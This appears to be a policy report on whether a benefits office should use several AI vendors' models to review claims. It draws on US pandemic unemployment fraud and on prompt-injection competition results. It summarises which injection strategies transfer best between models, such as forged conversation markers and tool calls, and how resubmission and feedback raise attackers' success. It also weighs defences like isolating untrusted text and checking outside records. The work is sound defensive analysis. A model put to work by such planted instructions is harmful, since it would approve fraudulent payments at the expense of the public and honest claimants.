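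In December 2020 Congress began requiring PUA claimants to document their past work. This should have closed the largest gap, but the states were slow to enforce it. Auditors reviewed 40 cases from early 2021, chosen by judgement rather than at random, and found that 18 claimants had received money without the documents. The audit therefore shows little about how well the requirement worked where a state applied it.

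### What comparing claims across states changed

The states already had a tool for comparing claims, the Integrity Data Hub, which their national association runs. Agencies can send it their claims, and it flags claimants whose details also appear in other states. It can compare only the claims that agencies send. In March 2020, only 3 of the 53 agencies were using its multi-state cross-match, so Michigan could have matched its claims against those of only two others. By March 2022, 43 agencies were using the cross-match.

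The value of such a tool grows much faster than its membership, because a match requires both states to take part. If a ring picked two states at random, these would be its chances of filing in two that both used the cross-match:

| Agencies taking part | Pairs of states covered, out of 1,378 | Chance that a random pair is covered (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (March 2020) | 3 | 0.2 |
| 19 (September 2020) | 171 | 12 |
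| 43 (March 2022) | 903 | 66 |

The hub also missed many of the cases it could have seen. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023) compared the hub's flags for September 2020 with the Inspector General's own data for the same 19 states, using the hub's threshold for how many claims were suspicious. The hub had flagged 735 claims, or 39.7 per cent of the 1,851 in the Inspector General's data. Together with the 12 per cent in the table, that means the hub would have flagged only about 5 per cent of suspicious claims by a ring that chose two states at random.

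Fraud rings choose their targets deliberately, and the states missing from the cross-match were among the largest. The 2025 audit found that California and Florida had not adopted the cross-match as a control, and that technical problems had kept Texas from completing it. The Labor Department says it has no authority to make states join. A consultancy that studied the hub for the department found that the hub is less useful when large states withhold data, and that many states sent only new claims, not continuing ones.

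The amount of fraud the cross-match has prevented is unknown. The state association counted 1.2 million times between March and October 2020 when a claim matched details in another state, but it must have used a looser definition than the one behind the 735 flags for September. A flag is only a reason to investigate, and states do not have to report what they find. The department measured the hub by the number of claims it received and the number of flags it produced.

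The Inspector General's own comparison of state records worked better but came late. The Labor Department at first held that it could not require states to hand over claims data for audits, so the Inspector General had to subpoena every agency. When the department changed its guidance in August 2021, the states had already drawn about 93 per cent of the money for the pandemic programmes. Matches found that late could not stop the payments, though they could still support prosecutions.

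Matching identities across states also misses a ring that uses each stolen identity only once. Of the 25 likely fraudsters in the four states, 14 had claimed in several states and 21 had used a suspicious address. Also comparing addresses, email accounts, phone numbers and bank accounts would catch more fraudsters, because a ring usually has many more identities than places to receive the money.

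### What speed and checking cost honest claimants

The collapse of the system also harmed honest claimants. At least 6.2 million of the 29 million people eligible for ordinary insurance between April 2020 and March 2021 waited a month or more for their first payment. Only five agencies met the federal standard of getting first payments to 87 per cent of claimants within two or three weeks. The Inspector General had previously linked such delays to unpaid bills, credit card debt and food shortages.

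The auditors attribute the delays to the volume of claims and the work of setting up new programmes, and do not estimate how much of the delay came from identity checks. In the table of four states, the state that paid PUA claimants most promptly also lost the most to fraud, and the slowest lost the least. We would expect this pattern if checks slow payment and prevent fraud, but four states are too few to establish it. Dropping checks did not make payments punctual either. More than half the agencies in the survey had suspended controls to pay faster, and 48 of all 53 agencies still missed the standard.

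Stricter identity checks also burden the victims. Under federal guidance, states should run a second identity check on anyone who claims under a previously stolen number, so the real owner may have to prove who they are twice because of somebody else's fraud. Some states, including Alabama and Texas, moved the false claim to a separate dummy record so that the debt would not follow the victim.

### Do forged documents pass several vendors' identity checks?

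Many organisations now check identity remotely. The claimant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and software judges whether the document is real and the faces match. The US Department of Homeland Security has tested several vendors' systems at a facility in Maryland. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that in the department's 2025 test of document checks, several of the seven systems were highly ineffective and none was robust. One vendor's system met the target for rejecting forgeries, and another's met the target for accepting genuine documents.

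These results give only each system's pass rate, so they do not show whether the same forgeries passed more than one system. If two systems each accepted 60 of the same 100 forgeries, anywhere from 20 to 60 could have passed both. An agency that wanted two vendors for safety would need each system's result on each forged document. The department also withheld the vendors' names, so a buyer could not use the published scores to choose even a single supplier.

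Systems did better at matching a selfie to the photograph on the document. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, 10 of 16 systems met all the minimum requirements and five met stricter goals. Some of the others failed at the basic step of finding and cropping the face on the document, which can harm honest claimants even when there is no attack.

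An earlier round tested whether systems could detect spoofs, which are attempts to pass off something else as a live face. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports Idemia's announcement that its system caught every attempt, and Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* credits ID R&D with the same result. If both are right, adding a second vendor would not have improved either system's result in that test. Neither score measures how a system would perform against a fraud ring that adapts.

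### How far the state fraud applies to language models

The false claims did not rely on adversarial text, such as the hidden instructions that litigants planted in court filings, or exploit a quirk in how a program read them. The fraud is therefore not evidence of how often an attack on one model works on another. It is also not direct evidence about votes or unanimous approval, because the agencies decided separately and no claim needed two of them to agree. The success rates should not be applied to language models either, because the government had waived much of its usual checking during the emergency.

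The states relied on evidence that nobody had checked, and a system of language models can have the same weakness. A model cannot tell from a genuine Social Security number that the sender stole it. If a claim combines a real person's details with a plausible statement, two models will probably both wrongly approve it, however little their training has in common. The benefits office is better placed than the states were, because it asks for payslips and a tenancy agreement, which a model can examine for signs of forgery. But only a source outside the claim, such as the employer's own records, would expose a perfect forgery.

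Using several vendors can also hide repeated use of an identity. If each vendor's system stores only the claims it has assessed, an identity that a fraud ring has used with three vendors looks new to all of them. A single office can avoid this by comparing all claims itself before passing any to a model, which the states could not easily do under 53 sets of laws. Separate agencies that each bought their own model and kept their own records would be in the same position as the states in March 2020.

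## Which kinds of diversity raise the cost of an attack

Separate state benefit systems paid out on the same stolen identities, and Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed on the same hard inputs. Many pairs of operating systems, however, had no known flaw in common. In each case, a second component made an attack harder only to the extent that beating it took work the attacker had not already done. The benefits office can judge each kind of diversity by how much work it adds for the fraud ring, how good the evidence for that is, and how much it burdens honest claimants.

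### What each arrangement costs the ring

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that contestants in the Arena competition succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, 4.8 per cent on Kimi K2 and 8.5 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the office used these three models and the ring's documents beat them at the same rates, the ring would need about 200 attempts per success against Opus alone.

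Attacks that worked on Opus also worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. If Gemini must also approve, the average number of attempts therefore rises from 200 to between about 250 (200 ÷ 0.81) and 450 (200 ÷ 0.44).

| Arrangement | Attempts per success if failures were independent | Attempts per success with the Arena's carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 alone | 200 | 200 |
| Opus and Gemini must both approve | 2,350 | 250–450 |
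| Majority of Opus, Kimi K2 and Gemini | 213 | 28–83 |
| Claims split at random between Opus and Gemini | 22 | 22 |
| Split caseload, and the ring can reach Gemini at will | 12 | 12 |

The ring can get a document past the majority vote by beating only the two weaker models, without beating Opus. Attacks that beat Qwen3 VL worked on other weak models 25 to 64 per cent of the time. If attacks on Kimi K2 carry over to Gemini at the same rate, between 1.2 and 3.1 per cent of documents beat both. Adding the few that beat Opus and just one of the others gives the range in the table. The vote would thus protect the office much less well than Opus alone, and would only have matched Opus even if the models failed independently.

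Splitting the caseload between Opus and Gemini is worse still, because a ring that can resubmit will soon reach Gemini, which it beats once in about 12 tries. If the office assigns claims at random and the ring cannot tell which model is reviewing each one, the ring needs an average of about 22 submissions to get one through. Roughly half of those go to Opus and nearly always fail.

Opus was the strongest model in the competition, and the best partner for it stopped only 56 per cent of the attacks that had beaten it. Adding a second model from the Arena would therefore have multiplied the number of attempts the ring needed by at most about 2.3. A second reading by Opus itself might have done nearly as well. When the organisers reran the attacks that had beaten Opus, at least half worked again. Some of the others may have failed only because its answers vary from run to run, so having Opus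 read every claim twice and requiring two approvals would have at most doubled the average, to 400 attempts. Part of the apparent benefit of a second vendor comes from reading the claim again.

### What the averages hide

Contestants beat Opus in only 13 of 37 scenarios. If they spread their attempts evenly, they made about 320 per scenario and succeeded about 1.4 per cent of the time in those 13. In the other 24, 320 attempts without a success are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.9 per cent. The office cannot know in advance which group its claims would fall into.

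An attack's chance of success also depends on how the office connects the model to its files. Against agents that used tools, contestants succeeded 0.6 per cent of the time on Opus and 8.9 per cent on Gemini. When the agents worked through a computer screen, the rates were 1.1 and 16.2 per cent. An office that let a model click through its old case-management system could therefore halve the number of attempts the ring needs against either model. The published rates count only attacks that the model's reply concealed. If attacks that the reply revealed are counted too, the number of attempts needed falls from 200 to about 50 against Opus and from 12 to about 6 against Gemini.

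Kimi K2's rate comes from fewer scenarios than the others, and the carry-over range for Opus depends on only 44 attacks.

The table's most important omission is reuse. It counts only the attempts needed for a first success, but a document that has got past Opus once does so again at least half the time, so each further approval takes at most about two submissions on average. If the ring wanted a thousand approvals from Opus alone, it would make about 200 attempts to find the document and about 2,000 to use it. With Gemini on the panel, the search would take 250 to 450 attempts, and each later approval perhaps four submissions. The search is a small part of the total in both cases. A longer search helps the office most if the office notices the failed attempts or recognises the document when it is resubmitted.

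### Differences between the models themselves

Different vendors may resell the same developer's model, and models from different developers may derive from the same earlier model or use the same filter. So the office should ask each vendor which base model its product started from, whether it was trained on another model's answers, and which filters it uses.

If two models have separate training lineages, the ring has to find text that works on both. Judging by the Arena's carry-over rates, this costs up to 2.3 times as much as attacking the stronger model alone. Angell and colleagues' similarity measure can help the office reject closely related models, but attacks may still transfer between models with a low similarity score.

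Robustness training, which teaches a model to withstand attacks, makes a bigger difference. The best and worst models in the Arena differed by a factor of 17, so an office that replaced Gemini with Opus would raise the ring's costs far more than one that added Gemini to Opus.

Two well-trained models may also have similar weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues ranked attack strategies by their success against each group of models. Imitating the markers that separate parts of a model's input was among the top three strategies against both the GPT and Claude families. Open-weight models were more vulnerable to a different set of strategies. The ranking is rough, since one person repeating a single method can change it, but it suggests that an office pairing the two strongest families gets less variety than it might expect from models built by separate developers. The phishing tests also showed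 that a model's resistance to planted commands is a poor guide to its resistance to forged evidence.

### Checks by ordinary code

An ordinary program can check a claim without interpreting its prose. It can add up the figures on a payslip, compare dates, reveal white text on a white background, or detect a document the office has already received. The ring cannot influence these checks with persuasive wording, and they work the same way whichever vendor's model reads the claim afterwards.

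A program could catch some of the attacks that transfer best between models. *CounterSteer* (2026) took attacks that contestants in a public challenge had tuned against other models and replayed them on OpenAI's gpt-oss and an unrelated Qwen model. Sixty-two attacks succeeded against both models, compared with eight expected if the two had failed independently. On each model, 90 to 97 per cent of the successful attacks imitated the structure of a conversation or a tool call. Attacks disguised by encoding or obfuscation transferred only about 0.4 per cent of the time. In the Arena reruns, too, forged tool calls, markers and messages were the three most successful strategies, each working about 30 per cent of the time.

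A program could neutralise these imitations in every document before any model reads it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point to the same remedy on the web, where sites limited a similar attack by encoding visitors' text so that browsers would display it instead of running it. This would hardly affect honest claimants, since payslips and tenancy agreements have no reason to contain such markers.

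The method is limited because ordinary language has no fixed grammar that separates commands from statements, so a false argument in plain English contains nothing for the program to remove. The text filter that caught every adversarial suffix aimed at Vicuna, but no fluent prompt, had the same results on Llama 2 because it did not use the model it was protecting. A statistical check may therefore make one class of attack harder against all vendors' models at once and leave another class unaffected.

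The scenario in the same challenge included two plain-language warnings against obeying instructions found in emails, and the second added little to the first. When the *CounterSteer* team removed both, the share of attacks that worked rose from 7 to 25 per cent, but it stayed near 7 per cent if they kept either one.

### Records the claimant does not control

Checking claims against outside records changes the ring's task more than adding another reader can. If the office compares the stated income with what the employer reported to the tax authority, no wording in the claim will help, and the ring has to find an identity whose real records fit the claim or corrupt the records. The best evidence for this is that the rate of likely fraud during the pandemic was far lower in ordinary unemployment insurance than in PUA.

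Stolen identities with good records will still pass, so the office also needs to match claims by bank account and address. Record checks are hardest on people whose records are thin or out of date, such as the self-employed, those paid in cash and anyone who has just changed jobs. If the office refuses claims because a record is missing, it will turn away many of the people the benefit is meant for. Referring them to a caseworker is slower but avoids that.

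### Designs in which a document cannot trigger a payment

A system can also limit what a successful attack achieves. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the rule that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. It describes six designs that follow the rule to differing degrees. In the simplest, the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. In another, the model commits to a plan before it reads anything untrusted. In a third, each document goes to its own isolated model, so one document cannot affect how the system treats another.

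In the dual-model design that Willison proposed in 2023, a planning model has access to tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model without tools. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) builds on this design. Its planning model writes a short program from the trusted request, and an interpreter runs it, labelling every value with its source and who may see it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), planted text that reaches the quarantined model can then only alter the value that model returns.

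The benefits office could apply this idea by having a fixed program ask an isolated model for a few facts from each claim, such as monthly income, employer and rent. The program accepts only numbers, dates or choices from a list, and labels these facts as the claimant's own statements. It then compares the stated income with the employer's figure, which it fetches from a government record. If they agree, the program pays the claim. If they disagree, or there is no record, it refers the claim to a caseworker. No model can issue a payment, change a bank account or open another claimant's file.

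Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar case in the screening of job applicants. If a separate, isolated model reads each résumé and answers in a fixed format, a planted instruction can still inflate the score of its own résumé, but it cannot lower anyone else's. The ring could likewise use planted text to get a false income figure out of its own claim, but it would gain little, because an ordinary forged payslip could have done the same.

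A fixed format is not enough by itself. Jev returns only fixed answers, yet Liu and colleagues found suffixes that changed 43 per cent of its correct answers. If the office asks the isolated model a question of judgement, such as whether a doctor's letter supports the claim, the ring can attack that judgement directly. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks in which untrusted text must drive a consequential action the deepest open problem in this approach, and a benefits claim is such a task. Current designs ask a person to approve these actions, but that person may tire and approve everything. The program can avoid this problem for facts that outside records cover, because the claimant did not write those records.

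Isolation makes agents complete fewer tasks and use more computation. In the figures Narisetty and colleagues collect, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected system, and used almost three times as many tokens. In their own tests, Progent, in which a program checks each action against a set of rules, cut the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. But the agent completed only 27 per cent of its tasks under attack, down from 45, and made about 15 times as many model calls. These drawbacks should be smaller for a claims office, because it handles one kind of task and can fix its plan in advance.

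These defences have faced less determined attackers than older defences have. Nasr and colleagues, cited by Narisetty and colleagues, adapted their attacks to twelve defences that mostly filter text or train the model, and broke most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. An attack adapted to Progent succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time, less often than the standard attack. That low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence, because the test used one handwritten attack on a small Qwen model. The test has not been peer reviewed and comes from a firm that is building a similar product. CaMeL's designers also showed that information can leak from their system by indirect routes.

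If the office uses several vendors' models, it has to treat each model's notes as untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to multi-agent systems, where an instruction planted in a database can pass from the agent that reads it to the agent that coordinates the work. A second vendor's model could inherit the attack in the same way by reading the first model's summary. Two readers that never receive each other's output can be more useful. The program can require both to report the same income, so planted text that makes one reader misreport the figure will cause a mismatch unless it leads the other to the same false number. Both readers will agree on a forged payslip that shows a clear figure, so that case needs the outside record.

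### Random assignment, feedback and limits on submissions

Random assignment makes a split caseload slightly less vulnerable, but only if each claimant keeps the same model. In the worked example, it raises the ring's average from 12 submissions to 22. If every resubmission is randomly assigned a model again, a document that reliably beats Gemini and always fails against Opus has an 87.5 per cent chance of getting through within three submissions. The office could derive the assignment from a secret key and the claimant's identity number, so that the same person always gets the same model and cannot work out which. Assignment by region, as in the Medicare trial, lets claimants work out which model they will get.

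Feedback matters more when several models must approve a claim. If the office's letters reveal which model rejected a claim, the ring may be able to get past Opus and Gemini one at a time, in a total of about 212 attempts, which would remove nearly all the protection the second model added. The office should keep scores and model names out of its letters, but it can still tell claimants that a payslip is missing or two dates conflict, because honest people need to know this to correct a mistake or appeal. Withholding feedback does not guarantee safety, as the contest against an email assistant showed.

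Limits on submissions multiply the effect of other defences. If each identity can submit only three times, an attacker who needs 250 to 450 attempts to beat both models must use about 83 to 150 stolen identities instead of one. In Anthropic's July 2026 figures, allowing fifteen attempts instead of one raised the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol more than sixfold. In the Gray Swan test that The Decoder reported, attack success rates against Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 went as high as 92 per cent.

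A limit per identity alone will not hold back a ring with thousands of identities, so the office should also count claims by bank account, address and device. Large households, shelters and advice centres, however, legitimately send many claims from one address. A claimant who has used up three attempts because of a scanning problem needs a way to reach a person.

### Random review and separate repair

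A caseworker who reviews a random sample of approved claims adds protection that the ring cannot get around by rewording its documents, because the wording does not affect which claims are sampled. Suppose the office samples 2 per cent of approvals and the reviewer recognises half the false ones. Each false approval then has a 1 per cent chance of exposure. The office has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one if the ring has 100 false approvals, and a 95 per cent chance if it has 300. The office can also use the sample to estimate how many false claims its models approve.

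Half may be too optimistic. A reviewer who sees only the file will miss a good forgery as easily as a model does, so reviewers need to call the employer or check the original records for the sampled cases. The office can review claims after payment so that honest claimants aren't delayed. Finding one false claim is useful only if the office then searches for others like it.

Separate vendors can also notice and fix a flaw at different times. Suppose an attack beats every model, and each vendor has the same chance of fixing its model on any given day, with an average wait of 30 days. If two models must both approve a claim, the first fix stops the attack, after 15 days on average. If two of three models must approve, the attack works until two vendors have fixed their models, which takes 25 days on average. If the claims are split among vendors, each vendor's share stays exposed for 30 days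 on average, the same as with a single vendor.

Real repairs are less regular. Developers responded unevenly to the reusable jailbreak template, for example. Two vendors may also depend on the same developer for the repair, or learn of the attack from the same news report. Under unanimous approval, the office benefits from the faster vendor's repair, but it needs to tell every vendor about an attack as soon as it finds one. Its contracts should require each vendor to accept these reports.

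### The kinds compared

| Kind of diversity | What more the ring must do | Evidence | Burden on honest claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor name | Nothing, if two vendors resell one model | Strong: models that share a source share most failures | None directly |
| Training lineage | Find text that beats two separately built models; at most about 2.3 times the attempts on Opus 4.5 in the Arena | Moderate; depends on 44 attacks | More referrals, since either model can object |
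| Robustness training | Make up to 17 times as many attempts, comparing best with worst | Strong for planted commands, weak for false evidence | Possible extra refusals, which vary by model |
| Ordinary code or statistics | Avoid forged markers, hidden text and figures that do not add up | Good for known classes of attack; no help against a plausible argument | Small, apart from unusual documents |
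| Records the claimant does not control | Steal an identity whose records fit, or corrupt the records | Good, from the pandemic programmes | Delay for people with thin or outdated records |
| Isolation of untrusted text | Change an extracted fact, because a planted command cannot reach the payment | Good on fixed tests; few adaptive ones | More referrals; higher running costs |
| Random assignment, limited feedback, caps on submissions | Use more identities and learn less from each failure | Calculation, and mixed results from contests with hidden replies | Less detailed letters; honest resubmissions can hit the cap |
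| Human review of a random sample | Risk exposure that grows with every approval | Calculation; depends on what the reviewer can check | Little if review follows payment |
| Separate detection and repair | Replace the attack sooner, if approval must be unanimous | Calculation, and one documented case of uneven repair | None directly |

Several of these need only one vendor. Outside records and isolation, which change the ring's task most, work with any model the office buys.

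### Testing vendors for shared failures

An agency that still wants two models can test how much the second would add. It has to send every product the same documents and record each product's result on each document, because pass rates alone are not enough, as with the federal tests of identity-document checks.

For a panel that must approve documents unanimously, the most useful figure is the share of documents getting past the first model that also get past the second. Dividing the first model's attempts per success by that share gives the attempts per success against the panel. A share of 50 per cent doubles the number of attempts the ring needs, while a tenfold increase requires a share of 10 per cent. The agency should also run the documents that got past the first model through it again, to check that the second vendor's model stops more of them than a repeat reading does.

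With only 44 successful attacks, as for Opus in the Arena, a measured share of 44 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 385 successful attacks. At the Arena's rates, an agency that sent random attempts would need roughly 5,000 to 9,000 of them to find 20 documents that beat both Opus and Gemini. It is more efficient to have skilled testers attack the stronger candidate first and then replay their successes on the others.

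Agencies can build on existing work. Dziemian and colleagues published their testing software without the attack texts and offer to run the full benchmark on request. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI hold all the competition's attacks. NIST presents such competitions as a way to assess how secure current systems are against attackers. The 95 attacks that the organisers published are poorly suited to comparing leading vendors because none worked on any closed model.

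Attack sets also become outdated quickly. Developers receive the attacks on their own models after each round of the competition, so an old set will overstate the robustness of a model trained against it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the developer Reflection, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. An agency buying late in 2026 could therefore ask for results from a recent round, since the rates for Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are for models their developers have since replaced. The report also describes a three-week contest against complete agent products, which are closer to what an agency buys than bare models are.

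Smaller tests can help with the shortlist. Helm and colleagues used their behavioural map to predict which quarter of 79 models would be easiest to jailbreak. With 50 prompts per model, compared with 2,622 for a full evaluation, the map scored 0.87 on a scale where chance would give about 0.25 and a perfect ranking 1. Adding the observed success rate on those 50 prompts raised the score to 0.94. With only five prompts, the combined method predicted better than the average for other models from the same provider. These results concern jailbreaks judged by a simple test for refusal phrases. They indicate how often a model fails, but not whether two models fail on the same document. Helm and colleagues also mapped 100 versions of one small model that differed only in their standing instructions. An agency should likewise test each product as the vendor will configure it.

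The last test should be an attack on the assembled system. Narisetty and colleagues propose using attackers who know the defence and reporting attack success, the share of ordinary tasks the system still completes, and how often it needs a person's approval. For the benefits office, these would be the share of false claims paid, the share of honest claims decided without delay, and the number of referrals per caseworker. The test documents should include false payslips and plausible but invalid arguments as well as planted commands, because models ranked differently under different kinds of attack. The agency would need to repeat the test after every major change of model, and the contract should require vendors to announce these changes.

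### Several vendors or one strong system

An office has reason to use several vendors because it may pick the wrong model if it picks only one, since the models' ranking changed from task to task in Anthropic's tests. An undiscovered flaw in a single model would also expose every claim that model handles, and the office might have no tested replacement. When the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, it had other suppliers to turn to.

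Splitting the caseload among vendors makes a total loss less likely and smaller losses more likely. Suppose each of three equally good models has a 10 per cent chance in a given year of developing a serious flaw, independently of the others. With one vendor, the office has a 10 per cent chance of exposing all its claims. With three, it has a 27 per cent chance of exposing at least a third and a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing them all. The average exposure is 10 per cent of claims either way. A government might reasonably prefer to split the caseload, because it can compensate for a bad month in one region more easily than for the collapse of a national programme. But the 0.1 per cent figure assumes that the flaws are independent, and attacks that beat the strongest model in the Arena usually beat the others. The comparison also assumes equally good models, and each weaker vendor added to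 the split raises the average loss.

Requiring unanimous approval avoids that problem, because a second model that works separately can only add objections. Even a gain of 1.2 to 2.3 times delays the attacker somewhat, and the office may notice the failures in that time.

Those who favour one strong system can accept all of this and still object to the extra work for caseworkers. If each model wrongly objects to 5 per cent of honest claims, independently, adding a second raises referrals from 5 to 9.75 per cent. In 10,000 claims, caseworkers would read 475 more. They could instead spend that time reviewing 475 claims drawn at random. If they recognised half the false ones, a ring with 100 approvals would have a 91 per cent chance of exposure. A second model might have stopped the first false payment, which random review would not, but random review works against documents that fool every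 model.

A single system is also easier to get right, because its builders have one configuration to test and one set of rules to verify. Every extra vendor brings its own filters, updates and ways of connecting to the office's files. Dziemian and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the Arena, calling for designs that restrict what an agent can do and prevent untrusted text from influencing which actions it chooses, because training individual models has not been enough. Such a design removes a weakness that two models would share if both had authority to make payments on the basis of a persuasive letter.

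The evidence favours using one strong model to decide each claim, inside a system that isolates untrusted text and checks outside records. The strongest reasons to have several vendors are to keep a tested replacement ready and to give the government an alternative when a supplier fails to repair a flaw. The office can keep a second vendor under contract for this and run its model on a sample of live claims without using the results to decide them. This would show how often the second model rejects false claims that the first approves, which the office needs to know before it puts both on a panel.
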